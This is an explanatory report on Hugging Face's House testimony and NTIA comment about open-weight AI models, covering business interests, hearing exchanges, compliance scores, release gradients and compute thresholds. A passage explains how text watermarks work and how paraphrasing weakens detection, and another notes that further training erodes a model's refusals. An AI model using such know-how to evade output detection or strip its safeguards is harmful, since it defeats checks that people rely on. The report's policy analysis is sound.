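# Hugging Face's testimony and comments to United States policymakers on open models

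## Hugging Face, open weights and the two proceedings

Hugging Face is a French-American company that runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models. On June 22, 2023, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told a committee of the United States House of Representatives that AI becomes safer and more accountable when developers work in the open. In March 2024, the company made the same argument in a 20-page comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was preparing a report to the President. NTIA published its report that July.

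Both proceedings dealt with what happens when a developer puts a powerful model on the internet for anyone to download. NTIA's was almost entirely about this.

### Weights and who holds them

An AI model of the kind at issue consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Software converts a typed question into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result back into words. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts them slightly, over and over, using an enormous quantity of text, until the output is useful. This process is expensive. Shahin Farshchi, an investor who testified alongside Delangue, put the cost of the most advanced generative models at more than $100 million each, according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Science, Space,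 and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Copying the trained weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy has most of what that spending produced.

A small clinic might want software to summarize the letters specialists write about its patients. It could use a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights. The clinic would send each letter through an API (application programming interface) to a model running on someone else's computers and get a summary back. The developer could log the letters, refuse some requests, change the model overnight or close the clinic's account. The clinic could instead download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, and run it on its own machine, so the letters never leave the building. If the summaries were poor, it could fine-tune the model without anyone's permission, which means training it a little further on a few hundred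 letters paired with good summaries to adjust the weights for the job. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but they see the data and set the terms.

Everything about open models that suited the clinic also suits someone who wants fake sexual images of a classmate or help writing malware. The developer doesn't see the requests, further training can erode a model's tendency to refuse, and nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. In the request for comment that opened its inquiry, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA listed the lack of monitoring among the risks of open models and asked whether there is any reliable way to regain control of weights after release.

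A company can publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others, as Google does. NTIA gave the model behind ChatGPT as an example of a closed or highly restricted model, and named Google, Meta, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as developers of publicly available ones. In its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), NTIA added that such developers do not always release their most advanced models.

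### The company and its stake

Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in New York City in 2016, according to Contrary Research, and became its chief executive, chief technology officer and chief science officer. All three are French. Delangue told the House committee that he had arrived in the United States ten years earlier barely speaking English, and that he could not have built the company anywhere else. Its first product was a chatbot, according to SiliconANGLE. Its lasting business was the Hub, a website where developers publish models and datasets and others download, test and adapt them. *Salesforce Leads Financing of AI Startup at More Than $4 Billion Valuation*, by Victor and Efrati, compared it to GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code.

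By Delangue's count, the Hub held over 200,000 open models at the time of the hearing, 5,000 of them uploaded in the previous week. In September 2026 Nvidia, the chipmaker that has agreed to buy Hugging Face, put the number of models at more than 3 million and the number of users at 18 million.

Most of those users pay nothing. Hugging Face makes its money from subscriptions, hosting for businesses and renting out computing power. In a late June 2026 post reported by The State of AI, Delangue said that annual revenue was running at more than $100 million and that the platform was free for 97% of users. Two months later, The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* gave the revenue figure as $150 million. The paying customers come for a catalogue that other people fill for free, and that catalogue exists only as long as developers may publish their weights. Requiring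 developers to ask a government agency before publishing would reduce what the company has to offer, and making the host responsible for what it hosts would add to its costs.

NTIA raised the second possibility openly in one of its roughly forty questions. It asked whether model hosting services should carry models that fail to meet certain safety standards, and who should write those standards. It named Hugging Face as the first example of such a service, so the company was partly answering a question about itself.

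Farshchi, another witness at the hearing, is a general partner at Lux Capital, a venture firm that first invested in Hugging Face in 2019 and, according to Lux Capital's *The emoji helping the machine learning community learn faster*, held a seat on its board. Lux had led the company's latest financing round, which valued it at $2 billion. Two of the five witnesses therefore stood to gain if Congress favored open models. The committee knew of this interest because its chairman, Frank Lucas, mentioned the Lux round when he introduced Delangue, and Farshchi named Hugging Face as one of his firm's companies. Later that summer, a new round valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion.

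Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, gave a commercial reason for the purchase: several big developers of closed models are designing their own chips so they can buy fewer from Nvidia, and Nvidia expects users of open-weight models to make up part of the difference. Nvidia has promised that the platform will stay open to every model builder and will not require its chips. Eric Hartford, who publishes an open-weight model called Dolphin, doubted in the same article that the platform can stay neutral, because its incentives will change with its owner. In October, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point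 for AI. The companies aim to close the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators agree, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Hugging Face's financial interest in open models is a good reason to check each of its claims against the evidence, but it doesn't show that the company's arguments are wrong. Developers who sell access to closed models have a financial interest in the opposite position.

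On the page listing its policy documents, Hugging Face says its researchers, engineers and lawyers do its policy work, with no separate public affairs department in charge. Margaret Mitchell, the Chief Ethics Scientist, and Irene Solaiman, the Head of Global Policy, appear repeatedly in this work. Mitchell pioneered the model card, a standard document that states a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. Solaiman wrote a 2023 paper arguing that there are many degrees of release between fully closed and fully open. NTIA cited that paper twice in the notes to its request for comment, along with a post on licenses from the company's blog, and the inquiry was already using some of Hugging Face's vocabulary before the company filed anything.

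### The House hearing

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology called its hearing "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest." In its *Hearing Charter* (2023), the committee said the purpose was to discuss how the federal government could advance AI in a trustworthy and beneficial way. That subject is much broader than open weights, and Delangue offered openness as his answer.

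Each witness had five minutes to speak, submitted a longer written statement and then took questions. Besides Delangue and Farshchi, the committee heard Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization; Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics at Harvard; and Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Several witnesses, including Delangue, later answered written questions, and the committee printed the answers with the transcript.

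At the hearing, the committee considered no bill on open models and held no votes, so the testimony could have an effect only by influencing people who heard or read it. Matheny suggested that companies should have to report very large training runs, such as those above 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). Four months later, the White House used the same number as a threshold in its executive order on AI, though that figure may well have been in circulation already.

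### The NTIA inquiry

The second proceeding began on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. In section 4.6 he directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to ask the public about the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and then to write the President a report with policy recommendations.

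The order covered only what it called dual-use foundation models. A foundation model is a general one that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use it had to meet further conditions, which NTIA repeated in its request:

- training on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data itself, without human labels);
- at least tens of billions of parameters, which for this purpose means weights;
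- usefulness across a wide range of contexts;
- high performance, or the potential for it after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

Delangue had told the House committee that much of what people share on the Hub is smaller and more specialized than the models NTIA's inquiry focused on. The inquiry therefore mainly concerned a small part of what the Hub hosts, though it was the part that worried people most. NTIA said it was also interested in hearing about other models.

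NTIA posted its request for comment on its website on February 21, 2024. The Federal Register (2024), the government's official daily journal, published it on February 26 under the heading "Notice; request for comment." Comments were due on March 27, thirty days after that publication. Anyone could write in, answer as many or as few of the questions as they liked, and expect their letter to appear in the public file.

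NTIA was collecting material for a report and proposed no rule. Commenters could hope to influence only the report's reasoning and recommendations. In a federal rulemaking, by contrast, an agency usually publishes the text of a proposed rule, takes comments on it, has to respond to the significant ones and then issues a final rule that people must obey.

NTIA said it received 332 comments. It also held two public events, and it said it based its findings largely on public input. The report came out on July 30, 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order. It recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict the weights for now.

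The agency assessed those risks in terms of marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what closed models and existing technology already pose. If a closed model or an ordinary search engine would give a criminal the same help, the open model adds little marginal risk, however serious the crime. Much of the later disagreement is about what belongs in the baseline for this comparison.

The report had no legal force. NTIA described its contents as "policy recommendations" in the NTIA (2024) fact sheet. Restricting the publication of weights would have required a law from Congress or a rule from an agency that already had the authority. The report could inform either step, and it showed developers where the administration stood. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had directed the inquiry, but the report remained as a public record of the agency's findings.

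These two filings were among many. Hugging Face's index lists 22 submissions to Congress and federal agencies between June 2022 and March 2026, including statements by Delangue and Mitchell to the Senate's AI forums in 2023, comments to the standards agency NIST on managing AI risk, and an October 2024 reply to the Commerce Department on reporting requirements for advanced models. More recent submissions cover the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and, in February 2026, the security of AI agents.

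Hugging Face's central claim is that openness makes AI safer and more accountable. The testimony and the NTIA comment remain the place to test it, because NTIA asked the public almost directly how making weights widely available can improve the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. It asked separately how the risks compare with those of closed models. An agency could decline to restrict open weights because the evidence of harm was thin, without agreeing that openness protects anyone, so whether the government accepted the company's claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true.

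## Clément Delangue's testimony to the House Science Committee

On June 22, 2023, Delangue submitted a written statement to the committee and gave a five-minute oral version that made bolder claims and left out his main concession. The official record, from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, includes both. Some other documents give the wrong month for the hearing. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, dated it to July 22, although the transcript was published on June 25. Chowdhury (2023), in *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing*, put the same wrong date at the top of her statement.

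### The written statement

Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, divided the case into three parts: access and collaboration, transparency and safeguards, and public investment.

In the part of his testimony on access, Delangue said that ChatGPT and its rivals grew out of research that other people had published, including the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. He then argued that wider access makes this kind of progress safer, because outsiders who can get hold of models and their training data can study how the systems behave, audit them, reduce their risks and find good uses for them. A fully closed system, he argued, shuts out researchers, auditors and democratic institutions, and can hide illegal or harmful training data.

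Delangue conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors." He wrote that people can misuse any system, open or closed, so every system needs measures against misuse. He called Hugging Face's approach ethical openness. It combines documentation, community moderation and technical controls such as gating, which makes users request access or accept terms before they download a model.

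Delangue argued that publication lets many more people find and fix problems, and that safeguards can deal with the misuse that comes with it. This is a more modest claim than "open models are safer." Whether openness is safer on balance depends on how much the additional people find and how much misuse gets past the safeguards, and he estimated neither. When he spoke to the committee, he said that openness creates a safer path because it gives civil society, academics and policymakers the means to counterbalance big private companies, and he didn't mention malicious actors. That argument is about power, and it could be right even if open models caused more misuse.

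Delangue's recommendations on safeguards applied to every AI system, however open. He wanted developers to document their models and datasets in detail because this encourages responsible development, makes developers think about things they might otherwise overlook, and leaves a record for reviewers. He added that writing down serious risks discourages developers from going further in an unsafe direction. That is plausible, but he gave no example. He asked for better ways to measure harm, naming bias and environmental cost, and for more money for NIST, the federal standards agency. He also listed safeguards already in use: software that detects text written by GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model), the safety filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and licenses that forbid certain uses.

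In the last part of his testimony, Delangue asked Congress to support small businesses doing research in the public interest and to fund the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers outside the big companies computing power and data. He wanted the program to include access to AI systems as well as hardware. He also recommended that NIST write versions of its risk guidance for particular kinds of system, such as language models. Most of the tools he gave as helpful examples were Hugging Face's own, including AutoTrain, which lets people without technical skills train a language model.

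A government could adopt nearly everything in the second and third parts even if it did not care whether anyone published model weights. The case for openness as a safety measure therefore depends on the first part, where Delangue offered two main pieces of evidence.

### Watermarking text with an open model

Researchers at the University of Maryland used OPT, a language model whose weights Meta had released, to develop a method for marking machine-written text so that software can recognize it later. Hugging Face helped them build tools so that others could try the method.

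A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software then picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. The Maryland method feeds the previous token into a pseudo-random function, which marks a fixed share of the vocabulary as "green." It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token before the software picks. The resulting text reads normally but has more green tokens than chance would produce. Anyone who knows the function can identify and count the green tokens without having the model.

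The count becomes a test statistic. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *s* are green, where γ is the green share of the vocabulary:

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green. An unmarked passage of 48 tokens should contain about 12 green ones. If it contains 24, z is 4, which happens by chance in unmarked text about three times in 100,000. If someone rewrites marked text until only 30% of the tokens are green, the watermark is still detectable, but the detector needs 1,200 tokens to reach the same confidence.

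In the original work, the researchers found settings that made watermarked text very easy to detect with little loss of quality, but they had tried only fairly weak models to rewrite the text and escape detection. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, June 2023), which Delangue's statement also linked to, reported harder tests, this time with Meta's LLaMA model and a variant of it called Vicuna. The tests measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random watermarked text higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

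On untouched text, the AUC was above 0.999. After GPT-3.5, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, or a purpose-built paraphrasing model rewrote the whole text, the AUC stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600. It was above 0.95 when 150 marked tokens were inserted into a human-written passage of 600. Human volunteers trying to remove the watermark did better than the models, but the detector still usually caught their versions after about 800 tokens, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000.

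This work does support Delangue's point. The method has to change the scores for possible tokens before the software picks one, and outsiders can't do that through a service that returns only finished text. The university researchers could do it because they had the weights on their own machines. The method is a real safety technique, and they tested it in enough detail for others to check its limits.

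Kirchenbauer and colleagues explain that the model's owner has to build the watermark into all outgoing text. The developer of a closed model can do this because every response passes through its computers. Someone who runs an open-weight model generates the text themselves and can leave the watermark out. Anyone with an unmarked model can also use it to rewrite marked text from elsewhere, which is roughly what the paraphrasing tests simulated. Research on open models thus produced a safeguard that works mainly for closed ones. Delangue was right that openness helped the research, but the example doesn't show that releasing a model makes that model safer.

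### The Stanford scores

Delangue also cited a Stanford team's grades of how well ten foundation model developers complied with the European Parliament's version of the AI Act. Parliament adopted that version on June 14, 2023, while the law was still under negotiation. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) published the grades a day later in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* They found 22 requirements for foundation models in the draft and kept the 12 that they could judge from public information. Three concerned training data, two computing power and energy, four the model itself, and three its deployment. The team wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, so a perfect score was 48. Two members independently graded every developer, and their grades agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected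 by chance). The whole team then settled the final scores by discussion.

Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), published on the morning of the hearing, reported some of the totals, while Tech Brew (2023) and The Decoder reported others.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, with Hugging Face | Open | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Open | 29 |
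| PaLM 2 | Google | Closed | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | Open | 21 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 7 |

Aleph Alpha, a German developer, came last with 5. Hugging Face helped develop the winning model through BigScience, a research collaboration. The Stanford team also thanked Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy head, among others, for feedback. Such feedback is ordinary practice and there's no sign that it affected the grades, but the committee didn't hear about it.

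BigScience scored 36 out of 48, which is exactly 75%. Bommasani and colleagues had written "at least 75%," but Delangue wrote that BigScience was the only developer to score above 75%. The error is trivial, and he was right that no other developer scored as high and that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic scored below 25%.

Delangue cited the Stanford study in favor of open weights, but he left out findings that matter more than the ones he mentioned. Open models took the top two places, but LLaMA, which the Stanford team also counted as an open release, came below both PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Scores also varied by kind of requirement. EleutherAI, whose top marks for disclosure Delangue mentioned, got 19 of the 20 points for data and computing but only 10 of the 28 for the model and its deployment, for a total of 29. Google's PaLM 2 did the reverse, with 11 of 12 points for deployment and 16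 of 36 for everything else. The team explained that open release makes it hard to monitor or control what happens to a model afterwards, which is the standard objection to open weights.

The grades are also weak evidence about safety because the team worked from public information and so mostly graded what developers disclosed. They acknowledged leaving out a few of the most substantive requirements because outsiders couldn't assess them. A developer that published everything about a dangerous model could outscore one that tested carefully but published little. Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the study, told Axios that developers often don't disclose how well their measures against risk work, so outsiders can't tell how risky some models are. This is a good reason to want disclosure, but it also means the scores don't show which model is safest.

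Developers can also disclose information about a model without publishing its weights. Google could have described its training data and energy use while keeping PaLM 2 closed. The Stanford team thought open developers disclosed more partly because organizations that value transparency tend to both publish weights and disclose information, whereas companies selling a product treat their data as a trade secret or a legal liability. They concluded that any developer, open or closed, could improve. OpenAI scored higher than BigScience on some requirements, and taking the better of their two grades on each requirement gives a total of 42, six points more than BLOOM's score.

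Delangue's written statement claimed only that open systems "can be more compliant" with regulation, which the scores support. In his spoken testimony, he offered BLOOM as an example of "safer AI thanks to openness," which the scores do not support.

He also told the committee that BLOOM was the model most compliant with the EU AI Act, which was then still a draft. The final text differs a good deal. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) counted 25 requirements in it for general-purpose models. Most require developers to give information to governments or to the firms that build on their models, and only one requires them to publish anything, a summary of the training data. Duties to test a model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it apply mainly to models that regulators class as posing systemic risk, which by default means those trained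 with at least 10^25 operations. Open-source models are exempt from many of the rules unless they fall in that class.

### Questions from the committee

Delangue answered questions from six members: Frank Lucas, Darrell Issa, Brian Babin, Valerie Foushee, Summer Lee and Ted Lieu. They asked mostly about regulation, copyright, small businesses and competition with China. None asked about the malicious actors mentioned in his written statement.

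Lucas, the chairman, asked how Congress could avoid rules that stifle innovation. Delangue compared AI to software, which has so many uses that governments regulate particular applications rather than software in general. He said Congress should likewise focus on the sectors and uses of AI that carry more risk. Lucas had asked Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, about the same approach moments earlier. Matheny said that with large foundation models, we may not know enough in advance to specify which uses should worry us. He wanted testers to examine the models themselves, including by red teaming, in which they deliberately try to make a model do harm. He said the government could require this testing through its contracts with the companies that rent out computing power.

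Nobody asked the two men to respond to each other, even though their disagreement is important. If the law regulates only uses, anyone may publish weights, and whoever later does something illegal with them is responsible. That works for a bank that builds a customer service chatbot, since the bank has an address and a regulator, but much less well for an anonymous user who doesn't intend to obey the rules.

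Babin came closest to asking about open release directly. He asked Matheny and Dewey Murdick how the country could keep basic AI research open while limiting the national security threats from sharing it. Matheny answered that people are still learning how the largest models could help with cyberweapons, biological weapons and massive disinformation. He recommended requiring some red teaming and evaluation "before publishing or open sourcing the largest models," because nobody can undo a release. Babin moved on before Murdick could answer. Delangue then asked to add something on whether open source is safe, but he argued instead that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China. That is an argument from American interests, and it does not rebut Matheny's proposal, because a developer could run the tests and then publish the weights.

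On copyright, Issa complained that AI companies had absorbed everyone's work without paying. Delangue compared Hugging Face to a library. He said society accepts book lending because it serves the public, and could likewise accept the use of protected works for open science while treating private commercial use differently. He added that no one can tell which copyrighted works went into closed systems. He was right, but open weights alone don't reveal this either. Readers need published data or documentation, and many of the developers in the Stanford study, which included open ones, scored 0 or 1 out of 4 on copyrighted data.

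The remaining exchanges were friendlier. Foushee asked what smaller companies need. Citing a study by Murdick's center, Delangue said that researchers and companies need good data and access to AI systems as well as computing power. He described marble cutters who use AI to detect materials and a print shop that uses it to design T-shirts. Lee asked how AI could help with environmental injustice. Delangue said that sharing models and datasets lets people report biases the builders wouldn't see, and that BLOOM's developers had published the carbon emissions from training it. Both are concrete benefits of working in the open, though publishing the emissions again required only disclosure, not the release of the model.

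Lieu asked whether large language models could ever make money. Delangue answered that they are a small part of AI and that companies increasingly use smaller, specialized models, since a bank's chatbot doesn't need to discuss the meaning of life. Lieu then asked how America could lead if competitors can copy everything. Delangue pointed to the published research behind ChatGPT. Lieu replied that he was fine with open research but had doubts about companies giving away their products, and said he would like to hear more about that later.

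Of the other witnesses, Shahin Farshchi, the Lux Capital investor, held views closest to Delangue's. He praised MosaicML, another company in his firm's portfolio, for giving customers the entire model so they can keep their data private, and he said that open-source technology saves companies selling to the government from reinventing things. He worried most that a few large companies control the computing power. He didn't discuss misuse of published weights.

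Like Delangue, Rumman Chowdhury wanted outside scrutiny of models, but she proposed a different way of getting it. She asked Congress to support independent researchers' access to models, fund red teaming and protect ethical hackers from lawsuits. She cited European rules that give researchers access to large platforms' data, and a British announcement that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give the government access to their models. She was also helping to organize a public red-teaming event in which thousands of people would attack models from open and closed developers. Developers can allow this scrutiny without letting the public download their models. If it works, closed models can provide much of the safety benefit that Delangue attributed to openness, provided that their owners cooperate or the law requires them to.

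Chowdhury did not favor heavy licensing, though. She told Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, that it would stop students from experimenting, and suggested that a license might be required only once a product reaches a certain scale. Delangue could have agreed with that. Murdick took no clear position on open release. He called for reports of AI incidents, outside audits and ways for the government to request important models and their training data. He also warned Congress against letting fear of China deter it from overseeing the industry.

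Matheny was therefore the only witness to propose a condition on publishing weights. It would have applied only to the largest models, and very few of the 200,000 on Hugging Face's platform were close to that size. Besides the reporting requirement for very large training runs, he wanted federal contracts to require security measures against the theft of large models. A government concerned about the theft of such a model would also have reason to be concerned about its developer publishing the weights.

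### Extinction and catastrophe

Nobody at the hearing used the word "extinction." Lofgren came closest in her opening remarks, when she said that some people had posited "existential risks to the very nature of our society," but she asked no questions about those risks.

Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican and an emergency physician, said half in jest that he had seen "documentaries like Terminator and Star Trek," then asked what guardrails would keep people employed and safe from systems that might outthink them. Chowdhury replied that the Terminator stories are very far from reality and that Congress should focus on harms already happening. Her examples were patients denied medical care or insurance because of a badly specified model, and people of color kept off kidney transplant lists by a faulty algorithm. Issa had also mentioned Terminator earlier, but said he was worried about patents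 instead.

Matheny gave the most serious treatment of large-scale harm in his answer to Babin about people using AI to build weapons. He had also warned in his opening statement that a major AI accident or misuse could make the country lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had damaged public acceptance of nuclear power. Delangue discussed neither catastrophic misuse nor loss of control over AI in his written or spoken testimony. The risks he named were mostly bias, misinformation, unfair treatment of artists and the environmental impact of training. Open models may well help with several of those, but he gave the committee no reason to think they would help against the dangers Matheny described.

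Three months later, Delangue took his case to the Senate. Hugging Face lists a written statement by him for the first AI Insight Forum, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held on September 13, 2023. CDIA's *Topics and Issues* names Chowdhury, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Nvidia head Jensen Huang among the other attendees. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that the forums were private, so the public couldn't follow the argument. In the House, members had questioned Delangue on the record, with a RAND president there to contradict him.

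Schumer devoted a session on December 6 to the risk of an AI catastrophe. He began by asking the seventeen participants for their "p(doom)," the probability they assigned to AI ending in disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. Nobody from Hugging Face was on the list of participants.

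## Which parts of a model count as open, and which models rules should reach

NTIA's first question to the public was how to define "open" and "widely available" for foundation models and their weights. The definitions would determine what any later rule applied to. In its March 2024 comment, Hugging Face defined the two terms separately, and neither definition depended mainly on whether people could download the weights.

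### Datasets, model and mechanisms

Hugging Face recommended judging openness on at least three components: the datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms for training and deploying it. It reasoned that a model's effects depend on choices at every stage of its development and use. For example, if a tool for sorting job applications marks women down, someone with the weights can measure the bias by running the tool on thousands of invented applications. Finding the cause is harder, because it may lie in the training data, in later fine-tuning or in the way the employer uses the scores.

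In reply to a later question, the company added process and documentation to the list. Its example was BigCode, a project it ran with the software company ServiceNow to train models that write code. BigCode published a "governance card" covering its funding, its main decisions and the reasons for them, how it handled personal data and security risks, and what the people who labeled its data were paid.

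Hugging Face still thought weights deserved special attention, for two reasons. Preparing the data and training a large model cost so much that most researchers can study one only if somebody shares the trained model. Releasing weights has also tended to lead to further projects that are more transparent than the original.

Many well-known open models are only partly open by the three-component standard. Meta lets people download its Llama models but doesn't publish the data it trained them on. Developers can also disclose their data without releasing weights, so someone who wanted to restrict weights could still accept this definition. Congress could require every developer to describe its training data, which would help auditors, and still forbid the publication of the most dangerous models. Hugging Face wanted transparency requirements for all commercial products, open or closed.

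### Breadth and scale

NTIA asked whether to define wide availability by the number of recipients, and suggested 10,000 or 1 million entities as possible cutoffs. Hugging Face gave no number. It distinguished the breadth of access (the variety of people who have it) from its scale (how many people have it).

A developer might let 300 applicants download a model, including hospital researchers, a civil rights group and several security testers. That is broad access on a small scale. A closed chatbot with 100 million users has large scale, but every user gets the same text box. Hugging Face's own example of breadth without scale was a form researchers could use to apply to see BLOOM's training data.

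Hugging Face also pointed out that people may not be able to use a model they can download. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights needs 810 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most people would use such a model through an API even if its weights were public.

The total harm from a model depends on how many people use it as well as on how often they misuse it. In a hypothetical case, if one in 100,000 users got past the safeguards of a chatbot with 100 million users, 1,000 people would be able to misuse it. If one in 100 users misused an open model with 50,000 users, that would be only 500 people. So Hugging Face was right that a closed model can do more total damage than an open one.

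But breadth and scale don't measure how much control a developer keeps after release. The owner of the chatbot can switch off a feature at any time, while the developer with 300 approved applicants can't undo the leak if one of them posts the file. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Hugging Face's comment listed LLaMA as an example of staged release and didn't mention the leak. The number of first recipients is a poor guide to how many people will have the weights a month later, and the cutoffs NTIA suggested have the same problem.

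Like Chowdhury's proposals to Congress, gating also poses a problem for the company's larger argument, because it lets varied and independent people examine a model without a public download. The best reply is that whoever controls access can turn away critics. Hugging Face seems to have recognized this, since it suggested in parentheses that an independent organization should decide who gets access.

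### The gradient of release

Hugging Face's policy head had already developed a finer scale in research the company funded. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted generative AI systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer chooses to show | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access as time passes | GPT-2 |
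| Hosted | A page or app for typing requests | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Outsiders can learn very little about a fully closed system. Solaiman noted that developers can show only flattering samples, such as pictures of animals, so that outsiders can't check how an image generator depicts people.

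Staged release is more a schedule than a level of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible misuse during that time. Anyone can now download all four. Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company gave people hosted access.

Hosted access lets users type a request and read the answer but do little else. An API lets them connect their own programs and run thousands of tests, though still under the developer's control. Researchers can use an API to discover things the developer hasn't announced. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used its testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models OpenAI offered through its API.

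A downloadable release ends the developer's control, and a fully open one adds everything else needed to understand the model or build it again.

The developer of a hosted, API or downloadable model can also either open it to everyone or gate it. Solaiman wrote that fully open systems cannot, by definition, be gated. BLOOM does not fit neatly into her fully open category, because researchers had to apply for its training data through the form that Hugging Face later cited to NTIA.

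Solaiman's main point was that each step toward openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control. She was franker about misuse than Hugging Face was in its comment to NTIA. She warned that training code and settings carry a high risk of misuse because others can repurpose them. Hugging Face asked NTIA to count training mechanisms toward openness without repeating that warning, and wrote that releasing training and test data usually reduces risk on balance. Her warning and the company's claim about data may both be true, since a published test set helps an attacker much less than complete training code and settings would. A regulator would still need to ask what each component lets people do. Solaiman's paper is better on this than the comment because it sorts components by whether they are used to access the model, analyze its risks, or replicate it.

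NTIA adopted the idea of a spectrum. Its July 2024 report had a section on it, cited Solaiman's paper, and quoted her estimate that serious research between the stages of a release takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Hugging Face can't take much credit for this, since NTIA's request in the Federal Register had already referred to "gradients" of openness. At least seven other commenters, including Google and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, also made the point, which people can easily accept even if they disagree about publishing weights.

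NTIA described the spectrum but limited its report to models with public weights, regardless of what else their developers had published. The executive order had asked about weights, so NTIA had little choice, but the decision also makes sense for a study of misuse. A criminal can use the weights to generate a fake photograph without the training data, but can't generate one from a model card alone. The three-component definition works better for accountability, because the public wants to know how a developer built a system and whether it did so lawfully.

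### Parameters and training compute

Besides deciding how to define openness, NTIA had to consider which models were powerful enough to worry about. The executive order measured this by size, with tens of billions of parameters in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, and by training compute, with a cutoff of 10^26 operations that the Secretary of Commerce could change. NTIA asked whether the compute cutoff would remain useful in the long term, particularly for risks from open weights.

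Hugging Face answered that no single variable, such as training compute (the number of operations used in training), reliably shows what a model can do. It also asked what crossing a threshold should trigger and how anyone would enforce or verify it.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute from two figures that developers often publish:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N includes only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

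| Model | N | D | C | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |

The order's cutoff would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released a week before NTIA published its report. To reach the cutoff with a model of that size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times what it used. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, would also have fallen below the cutoff. It took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B but scored higher on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

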